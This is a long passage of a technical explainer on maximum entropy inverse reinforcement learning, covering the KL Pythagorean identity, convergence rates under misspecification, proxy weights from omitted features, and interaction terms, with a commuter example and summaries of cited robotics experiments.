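Let ŵ be the fitted weights, and write KL(E‖w) for KL(E‖P_w). For any other weights w,

KL(E‖w) = KL(E‖ŵ) + KL(ŵ‖w)

To prove it, subtract KL(E‖ŵ) from KL(E‖w). The terms in ln E(τ) cancel, which leaves

Σ E(τ) [ln P_ŵ(τ) − ln P_w(τ)] = (ŵ − w)·μ_E − ln Z(ŵ) + ln Z(w)

The right-hand side depends on the expert only through μ_E. The fitted model has the same feature expectations, so replacing E(τ) with P_ŵ(τ) in the sum doesn't change its value. The sum is then KL(ŵ‖w) by definition. The result is called the Pythagorean identity because the divergences add up like the squared sides of a right triangle, with the right angle at ŵ.

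KL(E‖ŵ) is the part of the divergence caused by misspecification, which no choice of weights can reduce. KL(ŵ‖w) is the part caused by using w instead of the best weights, and it shrinks as the learner gets more data. In the coffee example, a learner that starts with zero weights gives each route a probability of 1/4, and its divergence from the commuter's choices is 0.549 nats. Fitting the weights removes 0.485 nats and leaves 0.064.

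The remaining 0.064 nats is also a difference in entropy. The fitted model's average log-probability depends only on feature expectations, so KL(E‖ŵ) = H(P_ŵ) − H(E) = 0.901 − 0.837. The fitted model's behavior is therefore slightly more random than the commuter's.

Arora and Doshi call the maximum entropy distribution "least wrong", which is true of its worst-case log-loss. Log-loss is the average of −ln of the probability that the learner gave to each route the expert took. The fitted model's log-loss is 0.901 nats for every expert whose trips have each feature 5/6 of the time, because it depends on the expert's behavior only through the feature expectations. Any other prediction has a log-loss above 0.901 when the expert behaves exactly like the fitted model, so the fitted model has the smallest worst-case log-loss over these experts. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational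 Rationalization*, prove a counterpart for games with several players, drawing on a general result by Grünwald and Dawid. But this guarantee concerns predicted choices, and a reward the features cannot express may depend heavily on distinctions that add little to the log-loss.

### Fitting in the other direction

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and minimizing KL(P_w‖E) instead of KL(E‖P_w) gives different weights. KL(E‖P_w) is large if the model gives low probability to a route that the commuter often takes, while KL(P_w‖E) is large if the model gives high probability to a route that she rarely takes.

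In the coffee example, the weights that minimize KL(P_w‖E) are about 1.92 on each feature, compared with 1.61 for the weights that match the commuter's feature expectations. The resulting model takes the route with both features on 76% of trips, and she takes it on 75%. Each feature is present on 87% of the model's trips and 83% of hers, so the model does not match her feature expectations. By her reward, it earns an average of 1.67 per trip, compared with 1.65 for her and 1.53 for the model that matches her features.

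When the commuter is noisily rational with reward R and β = 1, KL(P_w‖E) equals a constant minus the sum of the model's expected true reward and its entropy. Minimizing this divergence does well because it finds the policy with the highest such sum among those the model can express.

A learner usually can't compute KL(P_w‖E) because it requires the commuter's probability for every trajectory the model might follow, including those missing from the records. The model gives every available trajectory some probability, so a single route that she never takes makes the divergence infinite for all weights. KL(E‖P_w) requires only averages over the trips she takes.

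### Random transitions

The derivation above is exact when the commuter's actions fix her trajectory. For random transitions, the 2008 model rested on a heuristic argument. An obvious extension multiplies exp(w·φ(τ)) by the probability of the random events in τ, but this treats luck as something the commuter can choose. Suppose a back road always takes 20 minutes, an expressway takes 18 or 22 with equal chance, and the weight is −1 per minute. The average times are equal, yet under the formula she takes the expressway on 79% of trips, and 98% of those take 18 minutes.

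*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) avoids this by conditioning each decision only on what the agent knows at the time. The learner maximizes the entropy of the commuter's action choices without changing the transition probabilities, so in the example she is equally likely to take either road.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this version without assuming that any reward in the class explains the expert. They model the expert as maximizing expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of her action choices, where β is the rationality parameter. (They use β for the entropy weight itself.) Each reward then has a unique "soft-optimal" policy.

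Their learner uses min-max IRL. It looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the soft-optimal policy. The difference in return, including the entropy bonus, turns out to equal

(1/β) × KL(expert‖soft-optimal policy)

where the divergence is between distributions over whole trajectories. So falling short by this measure and being hard to predict are the same thing up to a constant. It follows that the excess risk, meaning the learner's loss minus the smallest loss any reward in its class achieves, equals 1/β times the excess KL divergence.

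With unlimited data, min-max IRL and maximum likelihood therefore choose the same reward. The model still matches the expert's feature expectations if the best weights are not on the boundary of the allowed set, because the gradient is still the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not state the Pythagorean identity, but it follows from this match and their formula for the divergence between two soft-optimal policies.

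With finite data, the two methods agree only if the transitions are deterministic. Suppose the expressway happened to be fast on seven of the commuter's ten recorded trips. Min-max IRL matches her recorded minutes, which include that luck. Maximum likelihood depends only on how probable her actions were in the states she reached, so that luck doesn't count for or against the expressway.

Maximum likelihood can use the data more efficiently for this reason, but its objective may have local maxima that aren't global when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem with one recorded trajectory in which two weight settings have losses of 1.29 and 1.48, while the setting halfway between them has a loss of 1.64. This can't happen with min-max IRL because its loss is convex. They leave open whether any method can be both data-efficient and computationally tractable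 when transitions are random.

### Fast convergence to the wrong reward

Earlier results, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour summarize them, had the excess risk shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. Their Theorem 4.4 improves this to 1/n for rewards that are linear in d bounded features, and it doesn't require the expert to visit every state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess KL divergence is at most a constant times

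β · [d⋆ ln(1/δ)/n + B² ln²(1/δ)/(λ⋆n²)]

Here B bounds the norm of a trajectory's vector of feature totals, and λ⋆ is the curvature at the best weights in the loss's flattest direction. The effective dimension d⋆ compares how much the feature totals vary under the expert with how much they vary under the fitted model. When the reward class is correct and transitions are deterministic, β·d⋆ equals the number of features. Misspecification or random transitions can make this product larger.

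The theorem requires λ⋆ to be positive, which means that every change in the weights changes the model's behaviour. The three-route problem does not meet this condition because it has only two distinct feature vectors. Weights of −0.30 per minute and zero per dollar of toll predict the same choices as −1 per minute and −1.05 per dollar. The analysis still applies if the learner ignores the directions in weight space that don't affect behaviour, but the data cannot determine how much the commuter minds tolls.

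The theorem also applies only with enough data, and its constants are large. In the coffee example, d⋆ = 2 and λ⋆ = 5/36. With the proof's constants, the 95% confidence guarantee begins at about 2,100 trips, where it limits the excess divergence to about 0.024 nats. The standard large-sample formula gives an average excess of only 1/n for n trips, or about 0.0005 nats at 2,100 trips.

The bound in Theorem 4.4 also has an unspecified constant in front of the misspecification cost, so taken literally, it would allow the learner to settle at some multiple of 0.064 nats. In Theorem D.6, in the appendix, that constant is exactly 1 and the bound holds for every n, although the term that shrinks with n has a larger constant.

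So the 1/n rate describes how quickly the learner approaches ŵ, which is not the commuter's reward when the class is misspecified. In the coffee example, the average excess of 1/n falls below the 0.064 nats of loss from misspecification after about 16 trips. A thousand trips would reduce the excess to 0.001 nats but would not change the loss from misspecification. More demonstrations on the same four routes would concentrate the learner's estimate of the parking weight around ln 5.

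### From divergence to lost reward

A small KL divergence does limit how much reward the learner can lose, including under rewards outside the feature span. The difference between two policies' returns is at most the range of the return (the best trajectory's total minus the worst's) times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in trajectory probabilities. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). Therefore

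return gap ≤ range × √(KL/2)

In the coffee example, the range is 2.20, so the bound is 2.20 × √(0.064/2) ≈ 0.39. The actual loss is (2/36) × ln 9 ≈ 0.122.

Some policies with the same feature expectations do worse. Policies that match these expectations can take the route with both coffee and parking on anywhere from 2/3 to 5/6 of trips, so they can do up to 0.183 worse or better than the commuter. The maximum entropy policy takes that route on 25/36 of trips, in the lower half of the range, because it treats coffee and parking as independent, while the commuter wants them together.

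The bound soon becomes useless for long tasks, because KL divergence adds up over decisions, and once it reaches 2 nats the bound is at least as large as the range. If the commuter faced the same four-way choice 32 times, the divergence would be about 2.05 nats and the bound would allow any loss. The real loss would be 3.9 out of a possible 70, or less than 6%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour discuss a sharper bound from earlier work on imitation. Its leading term replaces the range (2.20 in this example) with a measure of how much the value of the expert's choices varies (0.95). They warn that such bounds may still be vacuous if no reward in the class comes close to reproducing the expert's behaviour. If the true reward is in the class, they don't need the KL divergence, because matching features is enough to control the loss.

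### Experts who never vary

All of this assumes that the best weights exist. Suppose the commuter always takes the route with both coffee and parking. Any finite weights give the other three routes some probability, so none match her behavior exactly. Raising both weights always increases the likelihood, so they grow without limit during fitting.

A small sample can cause the same problem even when the expert's behavior varies. With ten recorded trips from the original commuter, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the two features is present on every trip, and that feature's weight then diverges.

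A deterministic expert does not always make the weights diverge. Suppose three routes take 14, 20 and 30 minutes, and the commuter always takes the 20-minute one for a reason the learner's features don't capture. Her average travel time lies strictly between the extremes, so finite weights can match it. The fitted weight is about −0.03 per minute, and the model gives her route a probability of only 34%. Weights diverge when the expert's feature expectations are on the boundary of what policies can achieve, which happens whenever she is strictly optimal for some reward in the span.

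Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee a finite answer by capping the length of the weight vector. For a commuter who always takes the route with both features, the fitted vector's length equals the cap, so the designer's choice of cap determines how random she appears. With a cap of 3, the model predicts that she takes that route on 80% of trips, and with a cap of 6, on 97%.

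## How does an omitted feature change the weights on the features that remain?

In the coffee example, the commuter seemed to like coffee shops in themselves because the learner could not represent the combination she wanted. Something similar happens when the learner lacks a feature entirely. If the missing feature tends to occur on the same routes as an observed one, maximum entropy IRL gives the observed feature a proxy weight, which reflects the correlation between the two features rather than the commuter's preference for the observed one.

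### Ten routes and a missing feature

Suppose the commuter has ten routes of equal length and cost, and cares only about avoiding heavy trucks. A truck-free route has a reward of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and any other route has a reward of 0, so at β = 1 she takes each truck-free route nine times as often as each of the others. The learner has no data on trucks. Its only feature, x, marks the routes that follow the river. The omitted feature, z, marks the truck-free routes.

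| Follows river (x) | Truck-free (z) | Number of routes | Commuter's trips | Fitted model's trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 4 | 72% | 59.2% |
| yes | no | 1 | 2% | 14.8% |
| no | yes | 1 | 18% | 5.2% |
| no | no | 4 | 8% | 20.8% |

She takes river routes on 74% of trips. There are five river routes and five others, so the model matches that figure when e^w = 74/26, which makes the weight on x about 1.05. The true weight is 0, because she does not care whether a truck-free route follows the river.

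The model takes river routes exactly as often as she does, but it takes truck-free routes on only 64% of trips, compared with her 90%. Under her reward, its routes average 1.41 per trip and hers average 1.98. Without the proxy weight, the model would pick routes at random and average 1.10, so on these roads the weight recovers about a third of the reward that would otherwise be lost by omitting the feature. In a town where the trucks use the river roads, the same weight would steer her towards the trucks.

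As in the coffee example, recording more trips would not help. With a thousand trips, the usual 95% confidence interval for the weight on x runs from about 0.91 to 1.19.

### Deriving the proxy weight

For each route, let φ be the list of observed features and ψ the list of omitted ones, and let the true reward be w*·φ + v·ψ. The commuter takes each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The model follows the same rule with the reward ŵ·φ. When rewards are small, exp(r) is close to 1 + r, so the probability of a route is close to

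(1/N)(1 + r − r̄)

where N is the number of available routes and r̄ is their average reward. The expected value of φ under these probabilities is φ̄ + Cov(φ, r), where φ̄ is the average of φ over the N routes, and the covariance also counts each route equally. This gives

commuter: φ̄ + Cov(φ,φ)w* + Cov(φ,ψ)v

model: φ̄ + Cov(φ,φ)ŵ

Maximum entropy IRL makes the two equal. The φ̄ terms cancel, and multiplying by the inverse of Cov(φ,φ) leaves

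ŵ ≈ w* + Cov(φ,φ)⁻¹ Cov(φ,ψ) v

The inverse exists as long as no observed feature is an exact combination of the others and a constant.

The vector v contains the commuter's weights on the omitted features, and Cov(φ,ψ) measures how each observed feature varies with each omitted one across the routes she could take. Cov(φ,φ)⁻¹ corrects for correlations among the observed features, so that two overlapping features do not both receive full credit for the same omitted one. The product Cov(φ,φ)⁻¹Cov(φ,ψ) contains the coefficients from a linear regression of the omitted features on the observed ones. The learned weights are therefore the true weights plus the coefficients that best predict the missing part of the reward as a linear function of the observed features.

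Among the ten routes, four in five river routes are truck-free and one in five of the others are, so the regression coefficient is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The formula gives a proxy weight of 0.6 × 2.20 = 1.32, while the fitted weight is 1.05. If a truck-free route were worth only ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 to her, both the formula and the fit would give 0.24.

The formula still holds for any w* when only the omitted part of the reward is small, provided the covariances count each route in proportion to how often the model with weights w* would take it. When transitions are random, the maximum causal entropy model has a similar formula, but the covariances are taken over the expected feature totals that follow each action at a junction. Only variation that the commuter controls affects the weights, so if fog slows every road and spoils every view equally, the resulting correlation between slowness and bad views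 creates no proxy weight.

### Omitted variables in regression and in choice models

In statistics, the same formula gives omitted-variable bias. If a regression of wages on years of schooling leaves out ability, the coefficient on schooling includes part of the effect of ability, because people with more ability tend to stay in school longer. The bias equals the effect of ability on wages times the coefficient from regressing ability on schooling. The formula is exact in least-squares regression, however large the effects are.

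In IRL the covariances are computed over all the routes the commuter could have taken, including those she never took. An analyst who suspects that trucks matter can therefore calculate the factor of 0.6 from a road map and a traffic survey, without any demonstrations. Only v remains unknown, and the analyst can work out how large it would have to be to explain the inferred weight entirely, which here is ln 9.

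*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes ways econometricians judge how much an unobserved variable could matter in a regression. Some add observed controls and measure how much a coefficient moves, and use this together with bounds on the share of variance explained. Others compute how strongly an omitted variable would have to relate to both the treatment and the outcome to overturn a result.

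Economists also study choices with the exponential rule that maximum entropy IRL uses, and they call the model a logit. In a logit, the effect of an omitted feature has an exact form. Group the routes by their observed features, and let g(φ) be the logarithm of the average of exp(v·ψ) over the routes that share the value φ. The commuter's share of trips with features φ is then proportional to the number of such routes times

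exp(w*·φ + g(φ))

A learner that observes only φ cannot distinguish the expert from someone whose reward is w*·φ + g(φ), where g(φ) is the log of the average of exp(v·ψ) over routes with the same φ. The proxy weights come from fitting a weighted sum of the observed features to g. For the ten routes, the average of exp(v·ψ) is (4 × 9 + 1)/5 = 7.4 on river routes and (9 + 4)/5 = 2.6 on the rest. The proxy weight is therefore ln(7.4/2.6) ≈ 1.05, which matches the fitted value.

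The exact form also shows why the approximation overshoots. As v grows, the commuter comes closer to taking only truck-free routes, four-fifths of which follow the river, so the proxy weight cannot exceed ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The approximation, however, keeps growing in proportion to v, and at v = 10 it gives a weight of 6.

### When the sign flips

A fitted weight has the wrong sign when the proxy weight opposes the true weight and is larger in magnitude. Suppose the commuter also dislikes the river roads because they flood, and the true weight on river roads is −0.5. In the ten-route example, the proxy weight of 1.05 adds exactly to the true weight, so the learner's fitted weight is +0.55. Any true weight between −1.05 and 0 would produce a positive fitted weight.

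When the learner observes several features, the weight on one of them can change sign even if that feature is uncorrelated with the omitted one. Suppose the learner observes minutes and traffic lights but not schools. Across the available routes, schools have a correlation of 0.6 with lights and none with minutes, while lights and minutes have a correlation of 0.5. If each feature is measured in standard deviations and schools have a true weight of −0.5, the formula adds −0.4 to the weight on lights and +0.2 to the weight on minutes. Long routes tend to have more lights but no more schools, so the extra penalty on lights penalizes them too much, and the increase in the weight on minutes offsets this. If the commuter's true weight on minutes is −0.1, the learner estimates it as +0.1 and infers that she prefers long trips.

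The regression therefore has to include all the observed features at once. Checking each one separately for correlation with a suspected missing feature is not enough.

### When an omission leaves the other weights alone

If the omitted features have the same distribution at every value of the observed ones, g is constant and therefore has no effect on choices. The learner then recovers w* exactly, however much the commuter cares about the omitted features. This requires a full choice set, such as four routes that cover every combination of river and trucks. With those routes, she takes river routes half the time, and the learner correctly gives x a weight of 0.

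Even then, the omission leaves the other weights unchanged but still makes the learner choose worse routes. It takes truck-free routes half the time, while she takes them 90% of the time, so it loses 0.88 per trip. That is more than the 0.56 it loses in the ten-route example, where the river gives it some information about trucks.

The condition is also easily broken. If the city closes the truck-free river road, three routes remain, and the only one along the river has trucks. The commuter takes it on one trip in eleven, and the fitted weight on x drops from 0 to −1.61, although her preferences have not changed. The available routes also change if trucks appear on different roads each day. Even if trucks appear independently of the river, each day's routes cover only some combinations of river and trucks, which shrinks the fitted weights towards zero.

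An omitted feature can change the weights on the remaining features even when it is uncorrelated with them, because it may still not be independent of them. In the five-cell row from Haug and colleagues, the learner observes only visits to the centre. Every path has a mirror image with the same number of centre visits and the opposite total reward, so centre visits and total reward are uncorrelated, and the small-reward formula predicts zero weight on centre visits. But at γ = 0.9 the optimal policy makes only about 0.54 discounted visits to the centre, while a walker with no preferences would make more than 2.4. To match the expert, the learner must put a negative weight on the centre, even though its true reward is 0.

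### How far the weights can move

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much a wrong model of human behaviour can distort inferred reward parameters. For any MDP with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, the paper constructs a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose data mislead the learner. The squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two allowed parameter settings. Hong et al. consider this unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator departs from the assumed model only at exactly the recorded actions.

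Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the parameters, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some constant c in every direction. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour to the assumed model, with both evaluated at the true parameters.

Hong and colleagues had human biases in mind, such as wrong beliefs about how the world works, but their bound also applies to an omitted feature. In the ten-route example, the commuter's choices diverge by 0.368 nats from those of a model with the correct weight of 0 on x. The smallest curvature between the true weight and the fitted one is 0.192, so the bound allows an error of up to 1.96 in the fitted weight, compared with an actual error of 1.05. The Pythagorean identity tightens the bound to 1.12 by replacing 0.368 with 0.120,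 the part of the divergence that changing the weight can remove.

The bound weakens as the expert becomes more consistent, because the curvature approaches zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one route. An error in the weights can also accumulate over a long task. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* proves that if feature vectors have length at most L, weights that are off by a distance Δ change a state's optimal value, including the entropy bonus, by at most LΔ/(1−γ), apart from a constant that does not affect choices. With L = 1 and γ = 0.9, an error of 1.05 could shift values by up to 10.5. This does not include the reward from the omitted feature itself.

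### A robot that cannot see the food

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct experiment on hiding a feature. Instead of demonstrations, the learner received pairs of trajectories labeled by which was better. It fitted a reward under which the probability of preferring a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is the logit model again with two options at a time, so omitting a feature should have similar effects. The reward was a neural network, so its "weight" on an input is the slope of the reward with respect to that input.

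In the researchers' feeding task, a simulated robot arm brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth. The true reward depends on the distance from spoon to mouth, the arm's effort, where the food ends up and the patient's comfort. The researchers generated trajectories by adding varying amounts of random action to a trained policy, then labelled pairs of them using the true reward. They learned a reward from these labels and trained a new policy on it.

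| Reward used to train the policy | Average true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with the food features visible | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned, with the food features hidden | −120.8 | 4.0% |
| True reward, policy cannot see the food | 128.9 | 99.0% |

The last row shows that a policy can feed the patient without seeing the food, so the failure came from the learned reward. With the food hidden, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The learned reward put more weight on one component of the distance between spoon and mouth, and on a joint angle and two components of the arm's action that are irrelevant to the task.

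This is roughly what the formula for proxy weights predicts, but the evidence on weights is weaker than the evidence on performance. Tien and colleagues note that the reward with every feature visible weighted the distance component similarly, so hiding the food cannot be the whole explanation. Their baseline also varies. Elsewhere in the paper, a feeding reward learned from 52,326 comparisons with all the relevant features visible led to a success rate of only 60%.

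They also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one with EPIC, a distance unaffected by shaping and scale. On the training trajectories, the distance was 0.684 with the food hidden and 0.165 with it visible. Noisy labels instead brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the training data (0.136) but further from it on the states that the trained policy visited. So hiding a feature distorted the reward even where there was plenty of data, but measuring this with EPIC requires the true reward.

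### Wrong weights with nothing missing

A reward model can misplace weight even when no feature is missing. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and the reward network had all the relevant inputs. It predicted 96.6% of the test comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. Arm speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the policy exploited this by spinning the arm as fast as it could. Removing the irrelevant inputs drastically improved performance, but removing the food inputs ruined it, so a designer who prunes features needs to know which ones matter.

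In a third task, the robot had to scratch an itch. The inputs were enough to determine whether the robot had scratched, but the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 1.3% of the time. Adding one input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance. In effect, the feature had been missing because the network did not learn to compute it, although it could have.

Scarce data can have the same effect. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe reward models for a robot arm that come to depend on irrelevant parts of a 19-number state when there are few demonstrations. They say more data could help resolve this. More data would not resolve the problem if the cause were a missing feature.

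Weights can also be undetermined, as in the three-route problem. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robots that imitate from images, shows that this also happens in a linear policy with correlated inputs, and that the choice among equally good weights does no harm until the correlation changes.

Refitting a reward after deleting a feature keeps the average of each remaining feature fixed and changes the weights, whereas deleting without refitting leaves the weights fixed and changes the averages. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives an example of deletion without refitting. Its features are normally distributed, and the reward gives weight a to one spurious feature and weight b to another, with covariance ρ between them. Optimizing this reward pushes behaviour along the second feature in proportion to ρa + b. Removing the first feature's term leaves the second feature's weight at b but makes the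 push proportional to b alone. If ρa is negative, this increases the push in the positive direction.

### Deleting features in IRL experiments

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which doctors choose between two treatments. Treatment A suits patients with low blood pressure, 25% of the total, and treatment B suits the others. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard method infers that B is better and that doctors err a quarter of the time. The maximum entropy model would give B a weight ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than A's. This difference reflects the mix of patients, so it would be zero at a clinic where half of them had low blood pressure.

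The researchers then deleted features in several experiments and measured how often standard IRL predicted the expert's actions. In a cancer simulator, the expert decides each month whether to give chemotherapy, based on the time step, the drug concentration and three tissue measurements. The learner's accuracy was 93.7% without one of the tissue measurements, 91.7% with only two tissue measurements and the time step, and 87.9% with the time step alone. Accuracy fell so little because the patients were similar and the expert treated them on similar schedules, so the time step was a good proxy for the state of the tumour. When the reward depends only on time, the weight on the time step has to account for whatever the tissue measurements explained.

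In their navigation task, no observed feature stands in for the missing one. The learner sees only the agent's position, and a hidden variable decides whether the expert turns left or right at a central junction. Standard IRL predicted nearly every action away from the junction but only 67.9% of those near it. So omitting a feature that nothing else predicts causes errors at particular places, while omitting one with a good proxy may barely reduce accuracy.

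In intensive-care records, where the expert is a real clinician treating low blood pressure, accuracy was 54.8% with time alone and 63.2% with time plus all 14 recorded clinical variables. With time plus only the variables that have little predictive value, it was 55.2%. The researchers report accuracy and likelihood but not how the reward on the remaining features changed. These results therefore measure how much an omission hurts prediction, but they do not test the formula for proxy weights.

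The loss can be large even in a single decision. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the expert acts on a variable that the learner cannot observe and earns α on average. The standard calculation implies that any policy would earn as much as the expert, but the policy it produces earns only 0.5α.

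## Which preferences cannot be written as a weighted sum of state features?

A commuter's reward can lie outside the feature span even if no feature is missing. A weighted sum gives each feature a fixed weight, so it cannot represent a commuter who cares more or less about one feature depending on the other features or on what happened earlier in the trip.

### Combinations of features

Let a and b be features that are either 0 or 1. Write R(11) for the reward when both are 1, R(10) when only a is 1, and so on. A weighted sum with a constant c makes these four rewards c + w_a + w_b, c + w_a, c + w_b and c. For any weights, then,

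R(11) − R(10) − R(01) + R(00) = 0

Statisticians call the left-hand side an interaction contrast. If it isn't zero for the true reward, no weights on a and b can reproduce that reward. It also limits how closely any weights can fit the reward. The weighted sum adds nothing to the contrast, so the contrast comes from the four residuals. If no residual is larger than δ, the contrast can't exceed 4δ. The largest residual is therefore at least a quarter of the contrast, and the best fit reaches this minimum by making all four residuals the same size.

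| a | b | Reward for "both" | Best fit | Reward for "exactly one" | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

For two features that are each 0 or 1, the contrast of a reward R is R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0), which is zero for any weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A reward of 1 for having both features, and 0 otherwise, has a contrast of 1, so even the best fit is off by 1/4 in some state. A reward of 1 for having exactly one feature has a contrast of −2, so the best fit is off by 1/2 and gives both features a weight of zero.

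People often want exactly one of two things to be true. For example, let a mean that a commuter's headlights are on and b that it is daylight. She always uses her headlights correctly, and a quarter of her trips are in the dark, so her headlights are on for a quarter of her trips. A maximum causal entropy learner with these two features matches that figure by giving headlights a weight of −ln 3 ≈ −1.10. The weight on daylight makes no difference because she doesn't control the sun. The fitted model then turns the headlights on for a quarter of trips in both daylight and darkness, so it drives without them on three quarters of dark trips.

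The same contrast can be computed from behaviour. In the logit model, a difference in log choice probabilities is β times the difference in reward, so if four available routes differ only in a and b, the contrast of their log frequencies is β times the contrast of their rewards. For the four coffee and parking routes this gives ln 27 − ln 3 − ln 3 + ln 3 = ln 9, which is the reward for having both. The fitted model's contrast must be zero, and its frequencies give ln 25 − ln 5 − ln 5 + ln 1 = 0.

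Adding the product ab as a third feature repairs the problem completely, because any reward on the four combinations equals

R(00) + [R(10) − R(00)]·a + [R(01) − R(00)]·b + contrast·ab

The reward for the commuter who hates expressways in the rain has a weight of −4 on the product and zero on the other two features, so the learner no longer penalizes dry expressways. The "exactly one" reward becomes a + b − 2ab.

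A designer who doesn't know which products to add must add many of them. With k features there are k(k−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten features and 190 for twenty. Pairs are not always enough. If the commuter wants three things together, the best weighted sum of the separate features is off by 1/3 for some combinations, and adding all three pairs still leaves an error of 1/8. There are 2^k − k − 1 products of two or more features, which is 1,013 for ten features and more than a million for twenty. With all of them included, every combination of features has its own reward and nothing generalizes from one combination to another.

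Adding weights also requires more data. For large samples, the average excess log-loss with d weights is d/(2n), which gives the 1/n found for the two weights in the coffee example. Adding all 45 pairwise products to ten features therefore takes about 5.5 times as many trips to reach the same excess. Some methods search the demonstrations for useful conjunctions instead of adding every product.

No method can find an interaction if one of the four combinations never occurs, because a constant and two weights can fit any three rewards exactly. If the commuter has never had to choose an expressway in the rain, her rewards on the other three combinations are all 0, and so are the fitted weights. Adding a product feature wouldn't help, because the data wouldn't determine its weight.

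### An experiment with missing cross terms

For features that take many values, such as room temperatures, the usual fix is to add cross terms, which are products of different variables. Someone who dislikes a temperature difference between two rooms has a reward of −(s₁ − s₂)² = −s₁² − s₂² + 2s₁s₂. A learner with only the squares can penalize each room for deviating from its own target, but it can't represent a preference for the rooms to match.

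*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* tests this mismatch in a simulated building with eight zones. A "follower" agent runs the heating and cooling, while a "leader" agent sets the insulation and airflow and tries to predict how the follower will react. The leader sees only the follower's behaviour, so it estimates the follower's reward by IRL. The true reward included cross terms, but the leader's estimate could use only the eight squared terms.

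The leader's average return was between −128.4 and −129.5 when the learner's features lacked the cross terms, and −129.6 when the learner had the right features. A leader that ignored its influence on the follower got −153.2. Leaving out the cross terms therefore did not measurably reduce the leader's return here, although the comparison uses only a few random seeds.

This is weak evidence that the learner recovered the follower's reward, because the leader's return can be good even when the learned reward is wrong. In another run, the researchers fixed the weights on three features at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8, and the leader still got −129.9. Their method discards directions in reward space that the follower's behaviour gives little information about, and those three features mostly lay in such directions. The leader also keeps updating its estimate as it changes the building,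 so the estimate mainly needs to predict how the follower will react to the next small change.

### A feature that matters only sometimes

The commuter avoids the school on weekdays because of the children, but she doesn't mind driving past it on Sundays, when there are none. Suppose two of her routes differ only in that one passes the school, and passing it is worth −3 to her on weekdays and 0 on Sundays. At β = 1 she takes the school route on about 5% of weekday trips and half of Sunday trips. If she drives on five weekdays and one Sunday, she passes the school on about 12% of all trips. A learner with a single school feature then gives it a weight of about −1.97, which is too weak for weekdays and too strong for Sundays.

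This is the same interaction between "school" and "weekday", except that the commuter can't choose the day. Multiplying the two features fixes the problem. But there are two ways to interpret the multiplication, and they have different consequences when someone reuses the reward.

The commuter cares about children as much on Sundays as on weekdays, but a school is a weaker sign on Sundays that children are around. When she is late for a meeting, she cares more about each minute of travel. Both cases can be written as a weight times a context factor times a feature, and the factor can be grouped with either the weight or the feature. Her route choices alone can't show which grouping is right. If the factor belongs to the feature, it should apply to any driver who cares about children, however much or little, but if it belongs to the weight, it reflects her own priorities and there is no reason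 to expect it in other drivers.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that context often changes a feature's importance without changing the underlying preference. In their example of a robot arm in a kitchen, the arm's distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot and is irrelevant when it is off, whether the owner generally prefers safety or speed.

They therefore learn the context effect separately. In an ordinary preference query, a person sees two states and says which is better overall. In their "contextual feature query", the person says in which state the robot better respects one particular feature, such as distance from the stove, or that there is no difference. If the stove is off in both states, the right answer is "no difference", however close the robot is. From these answers they train a small neural network for each feature, which takes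 the original feature and the whole state as inputs and outputs a "calibrated" feature between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features, with weights learned from a later round of ordinary preference queries. They used no demonstrations in these experiments, though they say the framework could be adapted to use them.

The tests used simulated people in three tasks where a robot arm carries a block, a cup or a utensil. The contextual variables were the heat of the stove and the weight, fullness or sharpness of the object. The baselines learned a shared representation from queries about 1, 10, 25 or 50 simulated preferences. Each method first got 100 training queries when context affected one feature, or 300 when it affected all three. After that, the method with calibrated features needed a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to reach the same accuracy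 at ranking pairs of states. Its advantage was up to 15% with only 5 to 10 preference queries, and narrower when context affected all three features.

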